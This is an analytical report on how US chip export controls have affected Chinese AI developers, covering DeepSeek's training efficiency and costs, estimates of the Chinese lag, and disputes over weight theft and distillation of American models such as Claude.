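DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights to process each token. At about 6 operations per active weight per token, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 trillion trillion operations. A dense model of the same size, which uses every weight for every token, would have needed about 18 times as many. The real reduction in computation is smaller, because a dense model could match V3 with far fewer than 671 billion weights. V3's design also doesn't reduce memory use, because the chips still have to hold all the weights.

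DeepSeek also saved memory by compressing the record that a model keeps of earlier tokens while it writes an answer. Without this record, the model would have to process the whole text again at each step, but the record grows with the length of the conversation and limits how many users a chip can serve. DeepSeek's models store a compressed version and work out the details from it when needed. According to DeepSeek, this made V2's record 93 per cent smaller than that of its previous large model.

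DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, whose links to other chips in the same server run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900. Slow links are a particular problem for a mixture of experts, because the experts sit on different chips and each token has to travel to its experts and back. DeepSeek's engineers dealt with this in several ways:

- They allowed each token to use experts on at most four servers.
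- They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication, and arranged the work so that a chip could calculate for one batch of text while sending another.
- They used 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplication, which halved the amount of data compared with 16-bit numbers.
- They avoided splitting single multiplications among the chips in a server, a common technique that needs very fast links.

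The last choice is the clearest evidence that the controls shaped the design, since Nvidia slowed those links only to comply with the 2022 rule. The four-server limit is weaker evidence because it reduces traffic between servers, and that network is a bottleneck for American developers too. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, thought the methods suited the H800 so well that DeepSeek had probably used that chip, as the company claimed.

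CSIS reports that US officials thought Nvidia would need years to design a chip like the H800 for China. But Nvidia could slow the links of finished A100s by blowing tiny fuses on them, and the H800 took only minor re-engineering. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not fix it until October 2023. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that if they had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on the much slower H20. Because V3 was developed under a rule with a large gap, it provides little evidence about what tighter controls could do.

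### What V3's published cost leaves out

DeepSeek's paper on V3 says training took 2.788 million chip-hours. That is about eight weeks on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.576 million, the figure that alarmed investors.

The paper stated that this figure covered only the training of the final model. It excluded earlier experiments, salaries, data and the price of the chips. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs took roughly 10 to 23 per cent of research compute. If the same was true of V3, the research compute behind it would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

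DeepSeek's hardware cost far more. CSIS cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous industry sources, that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers. They supposedly had 10,000 A100s and about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, including 10,000 H100s that they could not have bought legally. Some Chinese media claimed that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s. DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide this, and DePue's method cannot show whether it did so.

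### The attempt to train on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek later tried to train a model on Chinese chips and apparently failed. Smith and Burack (2025), in *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, quote a report that DeepSeek delayed its next model because of "persistent technical issues". According to the report, the causes were unstable chips, slow links between them and poor software. Smith and Burack work for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and use the episode to argue for strict controls.

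These faults matter much more in training than in inference. One failed chip can stop a whole training run, and one slow link can leave thousands of chips idle, while a fault during inference interrupts only a few users.

DeepSeek's later choices fit this difference. Both versions of its V4 model show the traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that DePue identified, but DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's chips for inference. Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips may have influenced DeepSeek's decision to try Huawei's as much as the US controls did.

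DeepSeek and Zhipu (Z.AI) are still working with Huawei on training systems, according to Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group. He told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the level of the leading Western developers.

### Renting, rationing and smaller releases

Moonshot instead rented most of its training compute abroad. The Business Times reports that in November 2026 it was looking for more capacity in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. It had also reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. These details come from unnamed sources, one of whom said that data centres in China could not make up for the loss of overseas compute. The controls are a likely reason for Moonshot's renting abroad, but the company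 did not comment and has not confirmed this.

Z.AI may have chosen to release a smaller model. Its much larger GLM-5.5 was behind schedule when it released GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026, building on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.AI claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. The US rule on remote access had taken effect only four days earlier, so it can hardly explain the choice.

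Other Chinese releases have been very large. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls it by far the largest model with published weights, almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4. A mixture-of-experts model can use few of its many weights at a time, so size alone is a poor sign of how much compute a developer had.

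Developers can also ration access. DeepSeek did this after releasing R1, and for a time it stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks for its outages, but CSIS thinks a lack of computing capacity is a far more likely cause. OpenAI, which faced no export controls, also limited use of GPT-4.5 at about that time because it was short of chips, so rationing shows a shortage but doesn't show that export controls caused it.

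Chinese executives who buy chips have described the shortage differently from those who sell them. Liang said in 2023 that his company had always wanted as much computing power as possible. When he blamed the chip bans in July 2024, he also said the company had no plans to raise money soon, so he was probably not making excuses to investors. In early 2025 Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent Cloud, suggested that a shortage of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI, according to AI Frontiers. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had a reason to sound more confident because his company had chips to sell. He told President Xi Jinping on 17 February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about US controls.

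Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. CSIS attributes this difference to using the H800 instead of the H100. That seems too large a difference for chips that differ mainly in link speed, and DeepSeek built V3 to avoid most of the slowdown, so Liang's figure may also include the effects of weaker methods and data.

### Letting others run the models

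A developer that publishes its weights does not need chips for every user, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. Much of this hardware is American. Epoch AI ran some of its tests of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models through the American cloud companies Fireworks and Together. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase use Chinese models on local servers. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to MiniMax's M2.7.

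A developer that releases a model openly can lose revenue, because other companies can sell access to the same model. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. A chip shortage would reduce the revenue lost through open release, because a company that cannot serve more users loses little when others serve them.

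*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares how often Chinese and American developers forked language-model projects around major US policy events. A fork is a copy of a software project that a programmer makes in order to use or change it. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference was largest around export controls that restricted compute.

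This is suggestive, but other events in the same weeks could have had a similar effect, and the study measures who used open software, not why companies published their models. Jin and colleagues describe the link as an association. They also trace China's official support for open development to 2015, long before the chip controls, though later policy documents connect it with technological self-reliance. Liang gave other reasons for open release in his July 2024 interview. He described it as a matter of culture that helps attract talented engineers, and thought keeping a model closed would not hold off competitors for long.

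### Whether scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued, nine days after R1's release, that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. Chinese engineers who could not add more chips had to find more efficient methods, while American engineers with plenty of chips were under less pressure to do so. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the methods.

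CSIS replies that every leading developer was already trying to save compute, because a developer that needs less to train one model can use the savings to train a better one. High-Flyer was also doing this before the controls. RAND adds that, over 12 years, better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months.

DeepSeek's V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. On this trend, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen to about a sixth in that time. Epoch AI estimates that V3 used about that fraction of GPT-4's training compute, but V3 was also a better model, so DeepSeek beat the trend. The table gives Epoch AI's compute estimates and its capabilities index, a scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

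| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (updated) | DeepSeek | March 2025 | 3.4 | 137 |
| Qwen3-235B (updated) | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | 3.6 | 139 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | about 66 (speculative) | 150 |
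| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

In August 2025 OpenAI, which had far more chips than DeepSeek, released gpt-oss-120b. It scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3.1 and had used only about a third more compute. Alibaba's model did better than either. This evidence suggests that Chinese developers were at least as efficient as OpenAI, though not dramatically more so, and OpenAI could have borrowed methods that DeepSeek had published.

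Prices follow a similar pattern. Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build a website for a fictional coffee shop. El Financiero reports that the job cost $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, but only $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna. American companies can make cheap models too, although prices may differ from running costs because of large profits or subsidies.

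Chip scarcity probably influenced which efficiency gains Chinese researchers pursued. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to US research, towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with less compute. CSIS concedes that DeepSeek favoured methods suited to the H800's limits.

Brookings also makes a stronger claim, that the controls may have sped up Chinese AI. If the controls cut a developer's compute to a fifth, the shortage would have to make its methods more than five times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Any gain on American rivals would also last only until they copied the methods. DeepSeek published nearly all of its methods, and CSIS reports that American companies were soon using them. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, scored five points higher and came out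 four months earlier.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap as the number of months since a leading model first reached the follower's current score. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

Epoch AI has compared the best Chinese and American models since 2023 in this way. It has also compared open models, whose weights are published, with closed ones, regardless of country. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, but this comparison leaves out Alibaba's closed models and includes American open ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has estimated the lag on cyber tasks, which test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. 80,000 Hours and Ahmed both give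 estimates for late 2026, the former drawing on dozens of tests and the latter citing Epoch AI's figure for two particular models.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
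| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and US models, late 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Ahmed | GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Small differences between these estimates mean little. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at four months, or 8 points. But it also finds that the leading score rises by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. The leading score rises in jumps, so the estimated gap depends on how and when a researcher measures it. Individual scores are also uncertain. The range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which equals about nine months of progress.

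News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage, which makes it sound negligible. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent. In July, ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing a fall from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June. In October, the state-run China Daily put the gap at around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

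These percentages depend on the scale. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, explains that the Stanford figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. On Arena's scale, a 39-point lead means that people should prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave that prediction unchanged but shrink the gap from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent. On Epoch AI's index, six months of progress is about 7 points, or less than 5 per cent of the leading models' scores, so a model that trails by a few per cent can also be six months behind.

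How far behind Chinese models appear also depends on the choice of tests. On 35 tests that Moonshot chose and published, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01. But Heffernan reports that a joint US and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest American models on cyber tasks. Easy tests hide differences. For example, most of the models that built the coffee website got a perfect score for how well it worked.

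Together, the estimates suggest that Chinese models were about half a year behind in late 2026. Qian also finds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the previous year consistently put them months behind, despite frequent claims that China was catching up.

### Why the lag does not measure the effect of the controls

The effect of the controls is the difference between the present lag and what the lag would have been without them, and nobody can observe the latter. Without the controls, Chinese models might still have trailed by six months. They might also have been ahead, which CSIS considers entirely possible given China's research output and its spending on data centres before 2022. In that case, the controls have set Chinese developers back by more than the present lag.

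It is hard to tell from the lag alone how much the American advantage in compute matters, because distillation may offset part of it. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of 13 months, about half of which Chinese developers win back through distillation. This fits the observed lag of 6.5 months. The formula d = ln r / ln g, where d is the lead in years, r is the compute advantage and g is the yearly growth factor of effective compute, gives a similar lead of about 12 months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

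But the controls caused only part of the 16-fold gap in compute, and the observed lag doesn't show how large a part. If the United States would have had eight times as much compute as China without the controls, they halved China's compute and account for a quarter of the 13 months (ln 2 / ln 16), or just over three months. If it would have had four times as much, they account for half, or six and a half months.

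The lag has other causes. Qian reports that Chinese AI companies pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that China's suppliers of specialised training data are at a very early stage. Some of these causes are hard to separate from the controls, because researchers also avoid Chinese companies that can't give them enough compute to try out their ideas.

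Smuggling, offshore chip rental and the H800 also make the effect of the controls harder to judge. A short lag may mean that compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe, or that Chinese developers got much of the compute they were supposed to be denied. The first explanation would count against the whole policy, and the second mainly against its enforcement.

Benchmarks also don't measure how many people a developer can serve, because running one takes only enough chips to run the model a few thousand times. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, according to 80,000 Hours, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. These numbers depend on popularity and access to foreign markets as well as on chips. Usage of Chinese open models is also a poor measure of Chinese compute, because much of it runs on other companies' hardware.

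CSIS predicted in early 2025 that the controls would have their greatest effect later, as American companies built much larger data centres. By late 2026, test results did not yet show Chinese developers falling further behind, and their lag was still close to its earlier average of seven months. Kyle Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, according to VOA.

The November 2026 rule may allow a better test, because it affects some developers much more than others. Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, who train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. If those two companies fall further behind during 2027 while the others keep pace, lost compute will be a more convincing explanation. Researchers would also have to allow for the American safeguards against distillation, which tightened at about the same time.

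## What counts as stealing a model

US officials and AI companies use the word "theft" for several acts, from copying a model's weights to asking a chatbot millions of questions. A common objection to the chip controls is that developers who cannot get chips have more to gain from stealing a finished model. The strength of this objection depends on what each act gives the taker and how much compute the taker needs to use it.

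### Four kinds of taking

| Act | What the taker gets | Compute still needed | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The finished model | Enough to run it | Exclusive use of the model |
| Taking training methods or code | Knowledge of how to build a similar model | Enough to train one | Part of its technical lead |
| Recruiting or planting insiders | Know-how, and possibly weights or code | Depends on what the insider brings | Depends on what the insider takes |
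| Adversarial distillation | Answers to use as training data | Enough to train most of a model | Its lead in particular skills |

A company whose weights are stolen keeps its own copy but can never regain exclusive use of the model, because the thief can copy the file again. The file is also easy to carry, since a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight and fits on a single hard drive. Stealing weights makes sense only for closed models, since anyone can download open ones.

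Methods and code include the software that runs a large cluster of chips, recipes for mixing training data and records of failed experiments. They can save a developer a lot of research, but the developer still has to train the model. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files described the systems used to train models but did not include a model's weights.

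Insiders can supply weights or methods. An engineer who changes employers may lawfully bring skill and experience, but not the old employer's files. A planted employee might copy the weights or only report which experiments failed.

Adversarial distillation is the large-scale use of one model's answers to train a rival model, against the wishes of the first model's developer. It requires no access to the weights, and CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that it therefore gets around the defences that American companies have built against weight theft. However, the developer can cut off the supply of answers by closing the accounts involved, whereas it cannot recall stolen weights.

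### How distillation works

Distillation has four steps:

1. A developer collects questions in areas where it wants its model to improve, such as programming.
2. It puts them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and stores the answers.
3. It removes answers that are wrong, repetitive or useless.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers.

In the last step, the student reads a question and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this with the token the teacher actually wrote and calculates a penalty:

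penalty = −ln p

Here p is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's token. If p is 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. The program then adjusts the student's weights slightly to make that token more likely. Once p reaches 0.8, the penalty is 0.2. After many such adjustments, the student also answers new questions of the same kind more like the teacher.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example of distillation in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use.

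Besides having a stronger model answer questions as a teacher, developers can use it to clean their training data or to grade their own model's attempts during reinforcement learning, according to CNAS. Grading requires a strong model when the task is hard, such as judging whether a large program still works after translation into another programming language, but not when the task is simple sums.

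Distillation works best for skills that a developer can cover with many examples and check easily, such as programming and mathematics. The student usually remains weaker than the teacher, for several reasons:

- A stored answer contains much less information than the teacher used to write it. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), explains that the student in traditional distillation learned from the teacher's probabilities for all possible outputs. A teacher might have given one word a probability of 60 per cent and another 35 per cent, but the stored answer shows only the word it chose.
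- Many American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which would be especially useful as training data.
- The student learns little about subjects that the questions did not cover, and a small student may be unable to learn everything in the answers.
- Imitation copies the teacher's mistakes too. To overtake the teacher, the student needs other training, such as its own reinforcement learning, which takes compute.

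Nobody outside the Chinese companies can measure how much they gain from distillation. According to CNAS, a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. Reliance on distillation would produce this pattern, but CNAS acknowledges that the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers had put their limited resources into the most profitable skills.

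CNAS nevertheless argues that the companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile. But answers cost little compared with a large training run, so even a small improvement could make distillation worthwhile. CNAS's argument therefore shows little about how much the companies gain.

### The accusations of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, its family of models. They had allegedly used a combined total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The company does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude's answers to train competing models without permission.

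Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the timing of MiniMax's requests to the company's public product plans. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its requests to that model. Anthropic did not publish the account records or logs that outsiders would need to check these claims.

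Two other American companies had made similar complaints that month. On 12 February OpenAI told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to TechInformed. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to obtain the reasoning of its Gemini models, but did not say who was responsible.

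The Chinese government has called such complaints groundless, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. But The Straits Times reports that at a private meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told American officials they were open to acting against distillation where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments.

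Nathan Lambert of the US-based Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for one stage of R1's training, in which the model learned to imitate good answers. A third of Anthropic's total would be 8 to 21 times as large as that, or roughly one order of magnitude, though CNAS claims it would be larger "by orders of magnitude".

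The comparison is also misleading for DeepSeek, which made less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. If these were of average length, DeepSeek obtained between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. Sokhansanj doubts that distillation explains much of China's progress, partly because DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges than the other two companies, yet its models are among China's most powerful. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and DeepSeek may have collected many more answers from OpenAI.

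Lambert's figures also suggest that training on the answers takes little compute. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, running as fast as they did when training V3, would process 150 billion to 400 billion tokens in about 14 to 37 hours. V3's full training run took about eight weeks. Distillation therefore adds little to the total training time, but a developer still needs enough chips to produce a good base model. It needs even more if it uses the teacher to grade outputs during reinforcement learning.

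### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused the company of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes his claim that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" to distil American models on a large scale. He said the government had information about this, but he did not publish it.

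Moonshot had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy. The day before, Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, had attributed the model's improvement to original changes to its architecture, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). He said, for example, that a new training method achieved with 20 trillion tokens what would normally take 40 trillion. CTV News reports that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment on the accusation itself.

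Huang's claims could all be true even if Moonshot also trained K3 on Claude's answers. A new architecture makes training more efficient and distillation supplies some of the data, so a lab can use both. He denied that Moonshot had replicated an existing model, which is narrower than denying that it had used one.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation in a post quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. He said sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a leading model in 15 days, since Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had come out on 15 July. The dates do rule out Fable as a source for most of K3's training, but they leave time for a short final stage, since training on hundreds of billions of tokens can take less than two days. Moonshot would also have had to collect Fable's answers, filter them and test the result,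 so Fable probably contributed little to the version released in July.

Several independent researchers called the accusation "political" or "reckless", Shen reports, and complained that the government had not justified it. But Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published some evidence for it, finding that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider.

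Greenblatt's result suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. It does not show which Claude model wrote the text or how Moonshot got it. People post Claude's answers online, and a developer may collect them along with other web pages. Even if Moonshot got the text directly from Claude, it could have come from a model older than Fable.

More allegations followed in September. On 8 September US agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency named six Chinese companies, among them Moonshot, that they said had systematically extracted data from American models since 2024. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a new account two days later. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's counts for four of the developers:

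| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | more than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | more than 3.4 million | June to July |

The total is nearly 12 times the figure Anthropic published in February. DeepSeek's count rose about 80-fold, which weakens the argument that it distils too little to matter. But the numbers are not final. In an earlier letter to two senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware. The campaign may have grown very quickly, or Anthropic may later have traced requests it had missed.

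Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had secretly sent some of its customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers to them as Kimi's and used the exchanges for training. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports nearly 300,000 requests in ten days, most answered by Claude's Opus models. On 30 September OpenAI reported a campaign against its own models, involving more than 15,000 users, and attributed the core of the campaign to people linked to Moonshot.

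These reports make it quite likely that Moonshot distilled American models. Two rival companies and several government agencies accuse it of doing so, and Greenblatt's result is consistent with the accusation. But IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to prove the allegations. The accusers also have a commercial interest in restricting cheap Chinese models. According to CTV News, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said that leading American developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

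Kratsios's narrower claim about Fable has less support, because the Moonshot requests that Anthropic described went mainly to Opus. The claim also does not show how much K3 owes to distillation. 李 reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who attacked K3's release as harmful to the industry, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

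### Whether distillation is theft

Sokhansanj argues that "theft" is the wrong word for distillation because no kind of intellectual property clearly covers what the distiller takes:

- Copyright protects a model's software code, which distillation cannot copy. It protects a model's answers only if a human contributed enough to them.
- Patents protect inventions, but distillation does not by itself copy a patented one. The leading American developers have not claimed that it does.
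- Trade secrets must be secret, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers.

The best case for calling distillation theft rests on trade secret law. A distiller with thousands of accounts can learn more about a model than any ordinary customer could. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a US appeals court let a trade-secret claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes proceed, even though each quote was open to the public. Sokhansanj replies that the case concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code, and that distillation involves neither.

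He allowed for an exception if distillers obtained a model's complete hidden reasoning, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic has since alleged that Moonshot extracted Claude's reasoning, and OpenAI has reported an attempt to extract its models' reasoning. If Anthropic is right, his argument is weaker, because a company that hides its model's reasoning has plainly tried to keep it secret. A court would still have to accept that text generated by a model can be a trade secret.

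Just Security calls the campaigns "industrial-scale theft" and recommends that the US government impose sanctions. But it concedes that whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets is a "novel question", and says charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, may fit better. Sokhansanj also considers that act more promising, so the two disagree less about the law than their wording suggests.

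In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that using information for an improper purpose does not in itself break the federal hacking law if the person was allowed to see that information. A customer who breaks Anthropic's terms by training a model on Claude's answers has therefore probably not committed a crime under that law, but a company that keeps returning under false names after Anthropic has blocked it may have.

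A test based on access does not settle every case. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of Claude's answers from data vendors. SenseTime would not have needed any false accounts. If the answers are property, SenseTime may have bought stolen goods. If only the way of obtaining them was unlawful, the vendors may be at fault instead.

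Chinese officials can point to American practice when they call distillation normal. Sokhansanj cites Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. American developers also trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, which might count as theft under a definition broad enough to cover learning from a model's answers. CNAS avoids this problem by limiting "adversarial distillation" to unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary or of companies under its control, so the term would not cover xAI even if it did exactly what Moonshot did.

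Opinions in China also differ. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". According to The Straits Times, Chinese developers have asked Beijing's industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins. US officials also distinguish legitimate distillation from theft. Kratsios has called legitimate distillation a vital part of creating open models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions only for covert, industrial-scale distillation that crosses into theft.

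### Which acts the incentive argument needs

The argument that chip controls encourage theft is most plausible for model weights. A developer that steals weights can skip the entire training run and needs only enough compute to run the model. This helps most when the developer lacks the chips to do the training itself.

The argument that a chip shortage increases the incentive to steal applies less well to methods than to weights. Most methods are useful only to a developer that has enough compute to train a model, so having more chips may make them more valuable. Methods that reduce the compute needed for training are an exception. The value of an insider depends on whether they take weights or methods.

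Distillation supports a weaker version of the argument. It saves a developer some compute, but the developer still has to pretrain its own model, so distillation cannot make up for a severe shortage of chips.

None of the accusations against Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax or Alibaba described here involves copying weights. The millions of exchanges with Claude are evidence about distillation, and they don't show that the controls encourage weight theft without a further argument. A company willing to distill a rival's model may not be willing to copy its weights, because a company caught distilling mostly loses accounts, which it can try to replace, while copying weights is a much clearer crime.

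## The argument that scarce chips raise the payoff to theft

In remarks WIRED published in 2024, Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, said that the chip controls hampered Chinese developers and so increased their need to steal software. He said an attack costing a few million dollars could yield model weights that had cost hundreds of millions to create.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Matheny (2023) asked for both chip controls and cybersecurity requirements for the leading AI developers. He worried most about someone using AI to develop cyber or biological weapons against which the United States had no reliable defence. He thought whoever did this would most likely have stolen the model from the United States or built it with American chips or chipmaking equipment. If so, theft and chip purchases can both lead to the same danger,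 and a country that blocks one has more reason to guard against the other.

### Who makes the argument

Sella Nevo, another RAND researcher, similarly estimated that someone who steals the weights saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*).

AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows the same reasoning. By mid-2026, chip controls and a lack of government support have left China with about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. Its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain, the American leader. DeepCent's weaker models help its researchers less, so China falls behind on algorithms too.

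Chinese intelligence agencies then step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. They think they might succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and improve its security. China's leaders therefore must choose between stealing the current model, which could speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 per cent, and waiting for a better one. They wait, and steal the current model's successor in February 2027.

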